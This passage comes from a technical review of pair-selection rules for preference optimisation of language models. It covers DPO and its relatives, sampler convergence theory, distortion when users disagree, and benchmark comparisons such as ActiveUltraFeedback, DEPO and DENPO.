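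With full coverage, both pairings lead to the same policy if training continues, but they can move a response's logit in opposite directions along the way. In a model with a separate logit for each response, a gradient step raises a response's logit if the response beats its sampled opponents more often than the policy predicts. In the first round, the policy predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. Under passive sampling, B wins 67% of its comparisons with the other responses, so its logit rises. When the enhancer writes A, B wins only 27%, so its logit falls.

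Language models don't have separate logits for whole responses. When Kim, Bai and colleagues trained on a single pair, the winner became more probable, but training on a full dataset made many winners less probable. They attribute this partly to similarities between responses.

*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) compares how fast training converges under different samplers, measured by the error in the policy's implied reward gaps after T gradient steps. If both responses come uniformly from a finite list, the error is at most 0.588ᵀ. The paper's mixed sampler combines uniform pairs with pairs that set a response the policy has learned to favour against one it has learned to avoid. The two kinds start with equal weight, and the second gains weight as the policy moves away from the reference model. The mixed sampler's error is at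 most 0.611 raised to the power 2ᵀ − 1. After five steps, the bound is 0.07 for uniform sampling and 0.0000002 for the mixed sampler.

The difference comes from the logistic slope, which scales DPO's correction to each pair. The slope is about 0.20 for A–B and 0.10 for A–C, so under uniform sampling no single learning rate removes both errors in one step. The mixed sampler, like PILAF, cancels the effect of the slope by drawing wide-gap pairs more often. One step then leaves only errors proportional to the square of the old ones. Shi and colleagues also prove that uniform sampling can't match this, using three responses with rewards of 0, ⅓ and 1.

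These rates are measured in gradient steps, not labels. The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that each response has its own parameter, and that gradients are exact, which would require unlimited labels at every step. With noisy gradients, the mixed sampler reduces the error only to about 14 times the noise level. Shi and colleagues give no matching guarantee for uniform sampling, but they don't prove that it fails.

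Two familiar rules, pairing the current policy with the reference model and pairing the best with the worst of n, can be interpreted as approximations to the wide-gap part of the mixture. But they leave out the other part, and the wide-gap part alone overcorrects. It would give a pair with a gap of 2 about 1.6 times the effective weight of a pair with no gap. The fast rate requires equal weights, so its guarantee doesn't carry over to these two rules.

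In their language-model experiments, a reward model supplied soft labels, meaning win probabilities instead of single outcomes. The same reward model then computed the win rates against the reference model on test prompts:

| Pairing | Safe-RLHF, rounds 2 / 3 | Iterative-Prompt, rounds 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference model | 70.4 / 73.3 | 71.2 / 79.0 |
| Both from the current policy | 71.0 / 78.3 | 77.5 / 83.5 |
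| Current policy with reference model | 70.2 / 78.7 | 80.3 / 82.1 |
| Mixed sampler | 71.9 / 80.7 | 77.7 / 84.4 |

The mixed sampler finished first on both datasets. Its two-point lead on Safe-RLHF is larger than the variation across three training seeds, but its 0.9-point lead on Iterative-Prompt is not. Sampling from the current policy instead of the reference model made a bigger difference than any later refinement.

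On Iterative-Prompt, pairing with the reference model led after the second round, but its average reward rose by only 0.3 in the third, compared with 1.1 for passive sampling. The reference model may have become too weak a comparison, but there was no such slowdown on Safe-RLHF.

### Few labels and better responses

When labels are scarce, the policy the developer ends up with can depend on how quickly A is compared with other responses. In a first round of ten pairs, passive sampling has a 14% chance of never comparing A with another response. The enhancer makes that comparison in nine pairs out of ten.

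To improve the data, Kim, Bai and colleagues instead pair the best of K samples with a separate plain sample. In their simplified model, each response is a number, the reward is minus the squared distance from a target, and the policy is a normal distribution. If the policy's mean is three standard deviations from the target, and K is large enough for the best sample to land on the target, the DPO loss has five times as much curvature as with two plain samples, which makes its minimum easier to find. Once the mean is on target, the best sample adds almost no variation, and the curvature falls to as little as half of what two plain samples give. In this model, selecting good responses helps most when the policy is still poor.

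In the same model, Kim, Bai and colleagues replace the reference model with the new policy after every round. They prove that, if every response is possible and training finds the exact minimum, the mean approaches the target at a rate that doesn't depend on the sampler, so the pairing can't change it. The variance shrinks at the same rate, falling from 1 to about 0.005 after ten rounds when β = 0.1.

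In another test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model was trained on an existing dataset whose preferred responses had been replaced with the best of the model's own samples. The process was then repeated. The model from the first round beat ordinary DPO in 52.7% of comparisons, and the model from the second in 58.6%. The second model had also trained for an extra round, so better data may explain only part of its lead.

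A pair with a smaller reward gap can be more useful than one with a larger gap. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores each pair by the absolute gap under the reward model minus the absolute gap that the policy already implies. Suppose the reward gap is 2.0 between A and C and 1.0 between A and B, and the policy already implies gaps of 1.8 and 0.3. The scores are then 0.2 and 0.7, so the policy has more to learn from A and B. Huang and colleagues trained two models on the top 40% of a dataset, selected by each of several such scores, and theirs gave the best results.

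### When the policy cannot fit every comparison

The counts n(i, j) matter when no available policy gives every pair the right win probability. Gopalan and colleagues show this with three responses whose rewards differ by the same amounts as those of A, B and C. Their policy has one parameter, θ. The policy multiplies B's weight by e^θ and A's weight by e^−θ, and leaves C's weight unchanged, so it can raise B's weight above C's only by lowering A's.

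If nearly all the labels compare B with C, DPO raises the probability of B. With β = 0.5 and a starting model that writes the three responses equally often, the trained policy writes B 87% of the time and A less than 2%. Expected reward falls from 1 to 0.90, even with unlimited correct labels. If nearly all the labels compare A with B instead, the policy writes A 67% of the time and expected reward rises to 1.42.

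Ordinary pairing rules can produce the same effect. When the reference model writes A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%, the first-round mix from passive sampling contains six times as many B–C pairs as A–B pairs. Fitting the one-parameter policy to that mix lowers its probability of writing A from 10% to 9%, while fitting it to the enhancer's first-round mix raises that probability to 54%.

The example exaggerates the problem, because a language model has billions of parameters and can fit far more than this policy can. But every response appears in the data, so the example also shows that coverage alone isn't enough. Gopalan and colleagues point out that training an accurate separate reward model and then using reinforcement learning would not lower the expected reward here. They also propose AuxDPO, which adds extra variables to the DPO loss to absorb the part of the reward that the policy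 can't represent.

### When the policy writes its own training data

Passive sampling creates a loop in which each policy determines the comparisons used to train the next. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses this loop mainly for IPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry model. IPO scores a response by its average chance of beating the sampled responses, so its optimum depends on the sampler even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

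With β = 0.1 and both responses in each pair sampled from the reference model, IPO multiplies the odds of A over B by 6.2 and those of B over C by 9.3. If both responses instead come from the optimal policy, which mostly produces A, the factors are 9.5 and 5.9. Sampling better responses more often therefore widens the gap between the top two responses and narrows the gap between the bottom two. Chen, He and colleagues prove more generally that, when preferences follow a consistent ranking, shifting the samples towards higher-ranked responses widens the gaps between good responses that satisfy a condition on their win rates.

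Over repeated rounds, their update is

log πₜ₊₁(y) = α log πₜ(y) + (1 − α) log π₀(y) + wₜ(y)/β + constant

Here α is the extent to which the reference follows the current policy, and wₜ(y) is the average chance that y beats a sampled response. A share λ of the samples comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. (Chen, He and colleagues write 1/β where this formula has β.)

The result depends on the preferences. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability ½ + a, and that the fixed policies are uniform. The even mixture of the three is then unstable if

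α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1

With a = 0.3, β = 0.1, a fixed reference and purely on-policy samples, the left side is 3, so the policy keeps cycling. Halving the on-policy share reduces it to 0.75, and small disturbances then die out. A stricter condition guarantees convergence from any starting point, for any preferences:

α + (λ/2β) · ‖P − ½‖ < 1

where ‖P − ½‖ is the largest singular value of the matrix of win probabilities after subtracting ½ from each. In the cyclic example with a fixed reference, this requires an on-policy share below 38%.

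When rankings are consistent, the risk is instead that the policy becomes too concentrated. If the reference follows the policy completely (α = 1), the policy concentrates on the top response until it writes nothing else. For smaller α, setting πₜ₊₁ equal to πₜ in the update shows that the policy settles at the same point as it would with a fixed reference and a KL coefficient of β(1 − α). At α = 0.9, the penalty is effectively a tenth as strong as the developer intended. Chen, He and colleagues find similar behaviour for DPO. With a fixed reference and correct Bradley–Terry preferences, though, DPO's exact optimum doesn't depend on the samples, so repeating the loop doesn't concentrate the policy further.

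The experiments simulated the update, without training a language model, on preference matrices built from human ratings of four responses per prompt. Of these matrices, 118 were cyclic and 4,924 had a consistent ranking. Larger α or λ/β caused stronger oscillation in the cyclic cases and more concentration in the others. The cycles arose because each pair was judged on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness, so these counts don't measure how often real users have cyclic preferences.

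The analysis assumes that both responses come independently from the same mixture, so it doesn't directly cover asymmetric pairs. With an even mixture of the current policy and the reference model, a quarter of the pairs contain two policy responses, a quarter contain two reference responses, and half contain one of each. A rule that always pairs a policy response with a reference response produces only mixed pairs, and its stability conditions could differ.

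### When users disagree

Different users may give the same response different rewards. Suppose 35% of users value A at 5.7 and the rest value it at 0, while everyone values B at 1 and C at 0. The average rewards for A, B and C are still 2, 1 and 0. Each user's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, but the pooled preferences don't. A beats B 52% of the time and C 67% of the time, while B beats C 73% of the time.

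No single reward function fits all three figures. Comparisons with C favour B, while direct comparisons favour A, so the fitted ranking depends on how often each pair occurs. With the final mix in the table, pairing with the reference model puts B ahead by 0.028, and passive sampling puts A ahead by 0.065. At β = 0.01, even a gap of 0.028 multiplies the odds of B over A by 16.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define *distortion* as the highest achievable average utility divided by the learned policy's average utility. They scale utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and let k measure how reliably users choose the response they prefer. For RLHF and DPO, the worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with k, and it is unbounded if the designer can freely choose how often each pair appears. An exploiting response and an exploring one come from different distributions,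 so asymmetric designs don't meet the assumption that both responses are drawn from the same source. However, the theorem describes the worst possible frequencies and doesn't show that any particular asymmetric rule produces them.

Nash learning from human feedback avoids this dependence by seeking an equilibrium policy, as the main agent in Ye and colleagues' design does. In the example, A beats both alternatives, so with no KL limit the equilibrium policy always produces A, whatever the mix of pairs. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning's distortion is at most (k/2)(1 + e⁻ᵏ)/(1 − e⁻ᵏ), which is about 2.5 at k = 5.

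*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) combines this approach with an asymmetric pairing rule. It assumes a fixed list of m responses and one comparison per user. The active rule draws one response from the current policy and the other uniformly from the rest of the list, while the passive rule draws all pairs with equal probability. The learner needs comparisons that involve the current policy's responses to find out whether any challenger beats it, and every pair drawn by the active rule includes one. The number of comparisons required is proportional to m − 1 under the active rule and m(m − 1)/2 under the passive one. For 100 responses, these factors are 99 and 4,950.

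The algorithm divides each result by the probability of choosing that pair, so a frequently chosen pair doesn't distort the estimate as it would in DPO. The uniform draw also keeps every response in the data, even one the policy has almost stopped generating. But the rule needs a short list of candidates, because a uniform draw from all possible texts would be gibberish.

In a study based on human ratings of four coffees, the active rule lowered distortion for the worst-off group of users from 1.091 to 1.080, though it wasn't consistently better early in the study. In another study, with six answers and ratings generated by a language model, the active rule lowered this distortion from 1.099 to 1.070 and matched the passive rule's final result with about half the comparisons.

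Serving different responses to different groups helped much more. In the coffee study, Nash learning with one policy for everyone had a worst-group distortion of 1.28. The three-response example shows why serving groups separately helps, since a developer who can tell which 35% of users value A can give A to them and B to everyone else, raising average utility from 2 to 2.65.

Choosing better pairs can't recover how strongly users prefer a response. If only 20% of users valued A, but valued it at 10 instead of 5.7, A's average reward would still be 2, yet B would beat it 58% of the time. Both the equilibrium policy and a fitted reward would favour B, whichever pairs the judge saw. Brodkey and colleagues prove that with one comparison per user and no informative group membership, even choosing pairs adaptively can't improve on the worst-case limit that Nash learning already reaches.

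## What do experiments that compare pairing rules show?

A fair comparison of pairing rules changes only which two responses the judge sees, and keeps the prompts, candidate responses, number of labels, judge and training loss fixed. Most experiments on online RLHF don't do this. Xiong and colleagues used offline baselines, Chen and colleagues tested SE-POPO with the same pairing as competing methods, and Han and colleagues left best-versus-worst sampling out of their language-model tests.

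Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, came closest to a fair test. They applied nine selection rules to the same prompts and candidate responses, then trained the same starting model on each resulting dataset.

### Nine rules, one pool of responses

Thirty open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters wrote one response to each of about 60,000 prompts. Each pairing rule selected two of the 30 responses to each prompt. One rule fixes the winner in advance. Under the others, a large judge model scored responses from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the response with the higher average won.

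Five of the rules need an estimate of quality before the judge gives its scores. This estimate is the average prediction of an ensemble of 20 small networks built on the frozen features of a reward model, and the spread of their predictions measures uncertainty. The ensemble trains on the new labels after every 64 prompts.

Suppose four responses have these estimated rewards and margins of uncertainty: A, 2.0 ± 0.2; B, 1.6 ± 1.0; C, −1.0 ± 0.3; D, −0.8 ± 1.5. The rules would choose as follows:

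| Rule | What it pairs | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | Any pair |
| Best of four | The best of four random responses with one of the other three | The best with any other |
| MaxMin | The judge's highest-scored response with its lowest-scored | A–C, if the estimates are right |
| DeltaQwen | The response from Qwen 3 32B, always the winner, with that from Qwen 3 0.6B | Depends only on who wrote what |
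| InfoMax | The two responses whose win probability is most uncertain | C–D |
| DTS | The top responses in two random draws of plausible rewards | A–B |
| MaxMinLCB | The response with the best worst-case win probability and its strongest plausible challenger | A–B |
| DRTS | The top response in one random draw with the bottom response in another | A–C 40%, A–D 30%, B–C 17%, B–D 13% |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the highest optimistic win probability | B–D |

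InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on *dueling bandits*, in which a learner repeatedly compares two options to find the best one. MaxMinLCB is the closest of the nine rules to pairing an exploiting response with an exploring one, because it pairs response A, which has the best-supported reward, with response B, which could plausibly beat it. Melikidze and colleagues designed DRTS and DeltaUCB to look for large differences in quality instead. DeltaUCB in effect pairs the response that has the highest upper bound with the one that has the lowest lower bound.

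The ensemble learns as labels arrive, but the policy generates none of the candidates and trains only once, after collection ends, so this is not a full iterative loop.

### Results for policies

Melikidze and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on each dataset and measured its gains on school mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2. They repeated the training with IPO and with SimPO, a relative of DPO that drops the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. Gains are in percentage points, averaged over the four benchmarks unless marked otherwise in the table.

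| Rule | Judge's average score, winner / loser | DPO | DPO without AlpacaEval 2 | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 / 3.56 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 12.3 | 16.6 |
| Best of four | 4.75 / 3.81 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 13.5 | 18.1 |
| MaxMin | 4.93 / 1.61 | 11.1 | 5.2 | 15.1 | 14.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 / 2.92 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 14.5 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 / 3.16 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −26.4 | 1.3 |
| DTS | 4.86 / 4.58 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 12.8 | 10.3 |
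| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 / 4.68 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| DRTS | 4.75 / 1.97 | 12.7 | 8.3 | 15.8 | 18.1 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 / 2.11 | 12.0 | 6.7 | 12.6 | 17.5 |

With DPO, the four rules that produce wide quality gaps between paired responses did far better than the rest. DRTS and DeltaUCB with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs outperformed random selection, best-of-four and the dueling-bandit rules with 60,000. The dueling-bandit rules other than InfoMax found excellent responses but usually compared them with other excellent ones. InfoMax often chose small, erratic models.

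The training loss matters at least as much as the choice of pair. Random pairs with SimPO gained more than any rule did with DPO. DRTS's lead over random selection shrank from 8.1 points with DPO to 1.5 with SimPO, which is the same as the standard deviation across repeated SimPO runs. MaxMinLCB did badly under all three losses. DTS, whose winners and losers had similar average scores, did much better with IPO and SimPO than with DPO, so the average score gap can't fully explain these results.

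The published gains for DRTS and DeltaUCB are somewhat overstated, because Melikidze and colleagues tried different settings for each rule that uses the ensemble and kept the one with the best benchmark results. When they ran the two rules with five random seeds, the average gains with DPO were 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB, each with a standard deviation of 0.6. Both are still well above random selection.

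On each of three other sets of prompts, MaxMin beat both DRTS and DeltaUCB on policy performance, by 0.7 to 3.7 points. But MaxMin needs the judge to score all 30 responses to a prompt, while DRTS and DeltaUCB need scores for only two. The uncertainty estimates therefore seem to reduce the number of labels needed rather than find better pairs. All three methods still need the 30 responses, which took about 600 GPU-hours to generate, compared with 32 for the selection loop.

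### Results for reward models

The same datasets gave a different ranking when Melikidze and colleagues used them to train reward models. The table shows gains on RewardBench 2, a test of whether a reward model prefers the right response, with datasets built from four sets of prompts:

| Rule | UltraFeedback | Skywork | Both combined | Tulu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.8 | 22.3 | 26.9 | 36.0 |
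| Best of four | 28.7 | 23.4 | 24.0 | 34.3 |
| MaxMin | 31.8 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 34.4 |
| DeltaQwen | 10.0 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| InfoMax | 29.7 | 24.4 | 30.0 | 30.6 |
| DTS | 22.4 | 21.9 | 24.7 | 24.3 |
| MaxMinLCB | 23.0 | 18.4 | 21.9 | 26.4 |
| DRTS | 31.2 | 25.6 | 30.9 | 34.8 |
| DeltaUCB | 33.9 | 26.2 | 29.2 | 38.3 |

DeltaQwen was the best rule for DPO on the UltraFeedback prompts but the worst for reward models on every set. InfoMax barely improved the policy but was about as good as random selection for reward models. Across five seeds on the UltraFeedback prompts, DRTS and DeltaUCB gained 27.7 and 28.2 points, about the same as the 27.8 for random pairs. Different ensemble settings might explain part of the drop from the main results. The evidence that seeking wide gaps improves reward models is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it improves DPO policies.

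### The delta learning hypothesis

DRTS and DeltaUCB build on the *delta learning hypothesis*, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025. Under this hypothesis, the difference in quality between two responses matters more for training than how good either one is. Geng and colleagues' method, DeltaQwen, creates this difference by pairing responses from models of different sizes, and it needs no judge.

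This could work because whatever the two responses have in common cancels in DPO's gradient. Suppose the policy's log-probabilities are linear in accuracy, up to a normalising constant. At the start of training, a pair with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.3 then produces the same gradient towards accuracy as a pair with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6. A model could even learn from a winner that is worse than its usual answer.

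*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues nearly the opposite, that the winner's quality matters most, because DPO is unlikely to produce a model that writes much better responses than the winners in its data. The paper says the choice of loser often matters less, and cites earlier tests in which pairing the best response with the worst or with a random one gave similar results.

Two of Melikidze and colleagues' rules, DRTS and best-of-four, both have winners with an average score of 4.75. Their losers differ, scoring 1.97 under DRTS and 3.81 under best-of-four, so comparing the rules tests whether the loser matters. With DPO, DRTS gained 12.7 points and best-of-four gained 3.6, which supports the delta learning hypothesis. With SimPO, both gained 18.1, so the loser made no difference to the average, and neither view holds for every loss.

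### How bad should the losing response be?

Xiao and colleagues compared pairing rules using a fixed pool of 200 responses per prompt, all from the model they were about to train. They marked seven positions in each prompt's distribution of reward scores: the highest score, the lowest, the mean, and one and two standard deviations above and below the mean. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairs of positions, keeping the prompts, scorer and loss the same.

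The best choice in most cases was a winner two standard deviations above the mean and a loser two standard deviations below it. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, this pair reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about three points more than pairing the highest with the lowest, which gives the widest gap. A pair with a narrower gap, with the winner two standard deviations above the mean and the loser one above it, reached only 34.6%.

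The highest-versus-lowest pairs had the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. Their interpretation is plausible. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of 200 responses is about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, and a response that bad may have an obvious fault that the model has already learned to avoid.

The paper's practical rule pairs the highest-scored of all n responses with the lowest-scored of five random ones. The paper describes the lowest of five as a stand-in for a score two standard deviations below the mean, but for normally distributed scores it averages only 1.2 below. The experiments therefore support using a moderately bad loser more than they support a precise position for it. With 400 samples, the rule reached 49.1% on AlpacaEval 2, while pairing the highest with the lowest of all 400 reached 42.0%. The published result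 for pairing the highest and lowest of only five samples was 48.2%, so most of the improvement over 42.0% came from avoiding the harm of an extreme loser.

*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) derives an ideal distribution for the losers when the winners are ordinary samples from the reference model. A general fact about DPO makes the result easy to follow. If winners always come from a distribution p and losers from a distribution q, the reward that DPO learns is log(p/q) plus a constant. For this to equal the true reward r when p is the reference model π₀, the losers must come from

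q(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(−r(x, y))

This distribution favours worse responses, but only gradually. If the rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of s, the average loser is s standard deviations below the mean. When s is 1, the average loser is much less extreme than the worst of 200 responses. The formula doesn't directly predict Xiao and colleagues' result, because their winners were far better than ordinary samples, but it also implies that an extreme loser can cause DPO to learn the wrong reward gaps.

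### Judging a gap against something else

A reward gap can be large because one response is better in a single important way, or because the two differ in almost everything. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, try to separate these cases. Their score, the *distance-calibrated reward margin*, is

(σ(reward gap) − ½) / (edit distance + log-probability difference + 1)

The edit distance is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one response into the other. The log-probability difference is measured under the starting model. Suppose one pair has a reward gap of 0.040, an edit distance of 430 and a log-probability difference of 120, while another has 0.035, 300 and 60. The second pair scores a third higher despite its smaller reward gap. The score likely also favors short responses, which need fewer edits.

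Huang and Goyal trained models on several kinds of pair. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval for two of them:

| Source of the pair | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| Best and worst of five from the model itself | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Best and worst of five from Gemma 2 9B | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Best and worst of five from Mistral 7B | 15.5 | 19.4 |
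| One from Gemma and one from Mistral, with a reward model choosing the winner | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| The same pairs, with Gemma always the winner | 13.3 | 10.3 |

Huang and Goyal conclude that two responses from the same source make better pairs than responses from two sources. But they select each same-source pair from five candidates and form each mixed pair from only one response per model, so the comparison varies both the source and the number of samples.

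Across the models Huang and Goyal trained, the dataset's average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone and −0.51 for edit distance. These correlations compare whole datasets that differ in many other ways. In a better test, they took the five responses the model had already written and chose the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the best and worst. For Llama 3.2, this reduced the average edit distance from 434 to 356 and the reward gap by about 15%. They report better performance in every setting, so more similar responses with a smaller reward gap can be the better choice even when all candidates come from the same pool.

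Earlier work recommended choosing pairs with a large reward gap under the reward model or a small one under the policy. These criteria often conflict, because many pairs have large gaps under both or small gaps under both. Huang and colleagues therefore score each pair by subtracting the policy's implied gap from the reward model's. For two models, training on the 40% of pairs with the highest scores beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard.

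The score ignores which response each model prefers, which protects it from some labelling errors. In one example, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2, while the policy preferred the right one by 5.5. A score that kept the signs would be 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and would give this error high priority. With absolute values, the score is 0.7, below the average of 1.3. But the score would also be 0.7 if the reward model had been right and the policy wrong, even though the pair would then be one of the most useful corrections in the dataset. The method therefore makes sense only when strong disagreements are mostly the reward model's mistakes. It also selects from existing pairs, so it decides which prompts to train on rather than which two responses to compare.

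### When the pair isn't the only change

Some newer online methods have reported gains over XPO, but the experiments don't show that better pairs caused those gains. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduces DEPO, which adds an uncertainty term to the bonus in POPO, the routine inside SE-POPO. The term has the same form as Xiong and colleagues' uncertainty for a single pair and uses features from a frozen language model. In the main comparison, all methods used the same starting model, judge and sampling scheme. Only the loss was set differently, but different losses lead to different policies, and so to different responses in later rounds.

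After three rounds, the results were:

| | DPO | XPO | POPO | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 | 41.6 |
| Held-out prompts, training judge: win rate | 72.5 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.1 |
| AlpacaEval prompts, training judge: average reward | −0.02 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The uncertainty term probably explains little of DEPO's lead. In the practical version, it is a fixed number for each past pair, so it can affect training only by changing how strongly that pair's bonus affects the policy. The paper scales the term to about 0.02 for a typical pair, and adding 0.02 inside the sigmoid changes that strength by at most about 2%. DEPO's comparisons did span more directions in feature space than the other methods', but it is hard to attribute this to a term with such a small effect on the bonus.

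The paper also varied the pairing while keeping DEPO's loss. The average reward after three rounds was 0.21 when both responses came from the current policy, and −2.63 when one came from the previous round's policy and the other from the reference model. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that a fixed reference model becomes a weak opponent, but the two pairings differ in both policies, so the reference model may not be the only cause. The average rewards for the older pairing are also identical to Chen and colleagues' in both rounds, even though they trained without a bonus, so this result may not be an independent replication. DEPO's default pairing scored 0.21 here but 0.66 in the main results, a difference much larger than DEPO's lead over XPO or POPO on the same measure.

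A test on programming problems determined the winning response by running the code instead of using a preference model. DEPO solved 62.5% of easy problems, 18.8% of medium ones and 9.7% of hard ones, compared with 57.6%, 14.5% and 8.7% for DPO. This is better evidence that the whole method helps, but it doesn't show which part is responsible.

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, change even more at once. Their practical method, DENPO, seeks a Nash equilibrium, as Ye and colleagues' design does. For each prompt, an older version of the policy writes one response and a separately trained explorer writes another. The judge compares each of these with four responses from the latest policy, rather than with each other.

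In the theoretical version, the explorer looks for responses about which past comparisons leave the most room for disagreement. DENPO replaces this search with a simpler objective whose exact solution is

explorer ∝ π_old · (π_new/π_old)^(1/b)

where b controls how far the explorer may move from the old policy. At b = 1 the explorer is the new policy, and at b = ½ it goes twice as far in the direction of the latest update. It therefore extrapolates from what training has just done and doesn't measure uncertainty. DENPO also adds a term to the loss that keeps the policy close to its previous version.

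Nan and colleagues compared DENPO with XPO and with INPO, an earlier Nash method that samples only from the current policy. All three started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and trained for three rounds. The scores below are averages over three runs:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Arena-Hard | Responses per prompt | GPU-hours per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | 40.8 | 45.3 | 16 | 12.5 |
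| INPO, default step size | 45.8 | 50.8 | 8 | 7.2 |
| DENPO, default step size | 44.3 | 50.7 | 8 | 15.9 |
| INPO, step size eight times larger | 26.8 | 17.7 | 8 | – |
| DENPO, step size eight times larger | 47.9 | 55.1 | 8 | – |

At the default step size, INPO did slightly better than DENPO. DENPO did better only after Nan and colleagues increased the step size, which ruined INPO's performance and also cut the KL coefficient to a quarter of its previous value. This suggests that much of the gain came from stability, which the extra loss term is meant to provide, but Nan and colleagues did not test the explorer without that term. The comparison with XPO isolates the effect of pairing even less well, because the loss and the number of samples also differ, and the XPO runs kept only the 70% of candidate pairs with the largest reward gaps.

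Nan and colleagues tested whether extra compute explained DENPO's advantage over INPO. They trained INPO for three more rounds, which brought it to nearly the same GPU-hours as DENPO. In the single matching run, DENPO had a small lead, scoring 46.5% on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, compared with 45.2% for INPO's best checkpoint.

### Why the studies disagree

The sharpest conflict is between DeltaQwen, which did well with DPO, and Huang and Goyal's fixed labels, which made Llama 3.2 worse on AlpacaEval. Both always label the stronger model's response as the winner. Label noise probably explains the difference. Huang and Goyal's reward model scored Gemma's response higher in only about 70% of pairs, so the fixed rule gave the other 30% the opposite label. Labeling the same pairs by reward score instead raised Llama 3.2's win rate from 10.3% to 20.0%. In DeltaQwen, the stronger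 Qwen model is about 50 times larger than the weaker one, and their average scores differ by 1.6 points on a five-point scale, so wrong labels should be much rarer.

Fixed labels also train the policy to imitate the winning model's habits. If the stronger model used emojis in 40% of its responses and the weaker one in 5%, the log(p/q) formula implies that DPO would learn a reward about 2.5 higher for responses with emojis than for those without. Huang and Goyal found that Gemma's frequent use of emojis spread to the trained models. A reward model trained only on responses from two Qwen models can likewise learn to identify which of them wrote a response, which would explain DeltaQwen's poor results on RewardBench 2.

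Label noise also helps explain why wide gaps do well in these experiments even though Fisher information favours narrow ones. The information calculation assumes that two nearly equal responses each win about half the time, so repeated labels cancel out. In Melikidze and colleagues' data, the higher-scored response always wins. A lead of 0.1 points produces the same label as a lead of 3 points, and the DPO loss treats both labels alike. Their judge agreed with people only 63% of the time on data from AlpacaEval, and its errors are probably most common when the scores are close.

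The theory also tends to assume that the policy can write the responses being compared. Melikidze and colleagues' candidates come from other models, and the results depended heavily on which models were used. DRTS gained 11.2 points with all 30 models, 7.3 with the 15 smallest and only 1.7 with the 15 largest. The 1.7-point gain is no better than what the dueling-bandit rules achieved with all 30. An 8-billion-parameter model may learn little from comparing two responses that are both far better than anything it would write. The poor results for MaxMinLCB are therefore weak evidence against pairing an exploiting response with an exploring one when the policy writes both.

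Finally, Xiao et al. and Huang and Goyal each used a single reward model both to select pairs and to decide the winners, so their experiments test which examples best teach a known reward. A pair with a wide reward gap can be an excellent teaching example even if its label reveals nothing new. InfoMax has the opposite strengths, because the labels on its pairs are informative even when the pairs are poor teaching examples. This fits its results. It produced useful data for a reward model, which has to learn the judge's preferences, but almost useless data for a DPO policy.

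Evaluating with the training judge can make an improvement look more general than it is. DEPO's held-out tests use the training judge, but its AlpacaEval 2 and programming results do not. The measured improvement can also change between two outside judges. DENPO's lead over INPO on AlpacaEval 2, with each at its best step size, was 4.6 points with GPT-4o mini as the judge and 2.1 with GPT-4 Turbo. A more accurate judge does not always produce a better policy. Melikidze and colleagues tried a reward model that scored 83.9% on RewardBench 2, but policies trained on its labels were significantly worse than those trained with the judge they eventually used, which scored 74.4%.
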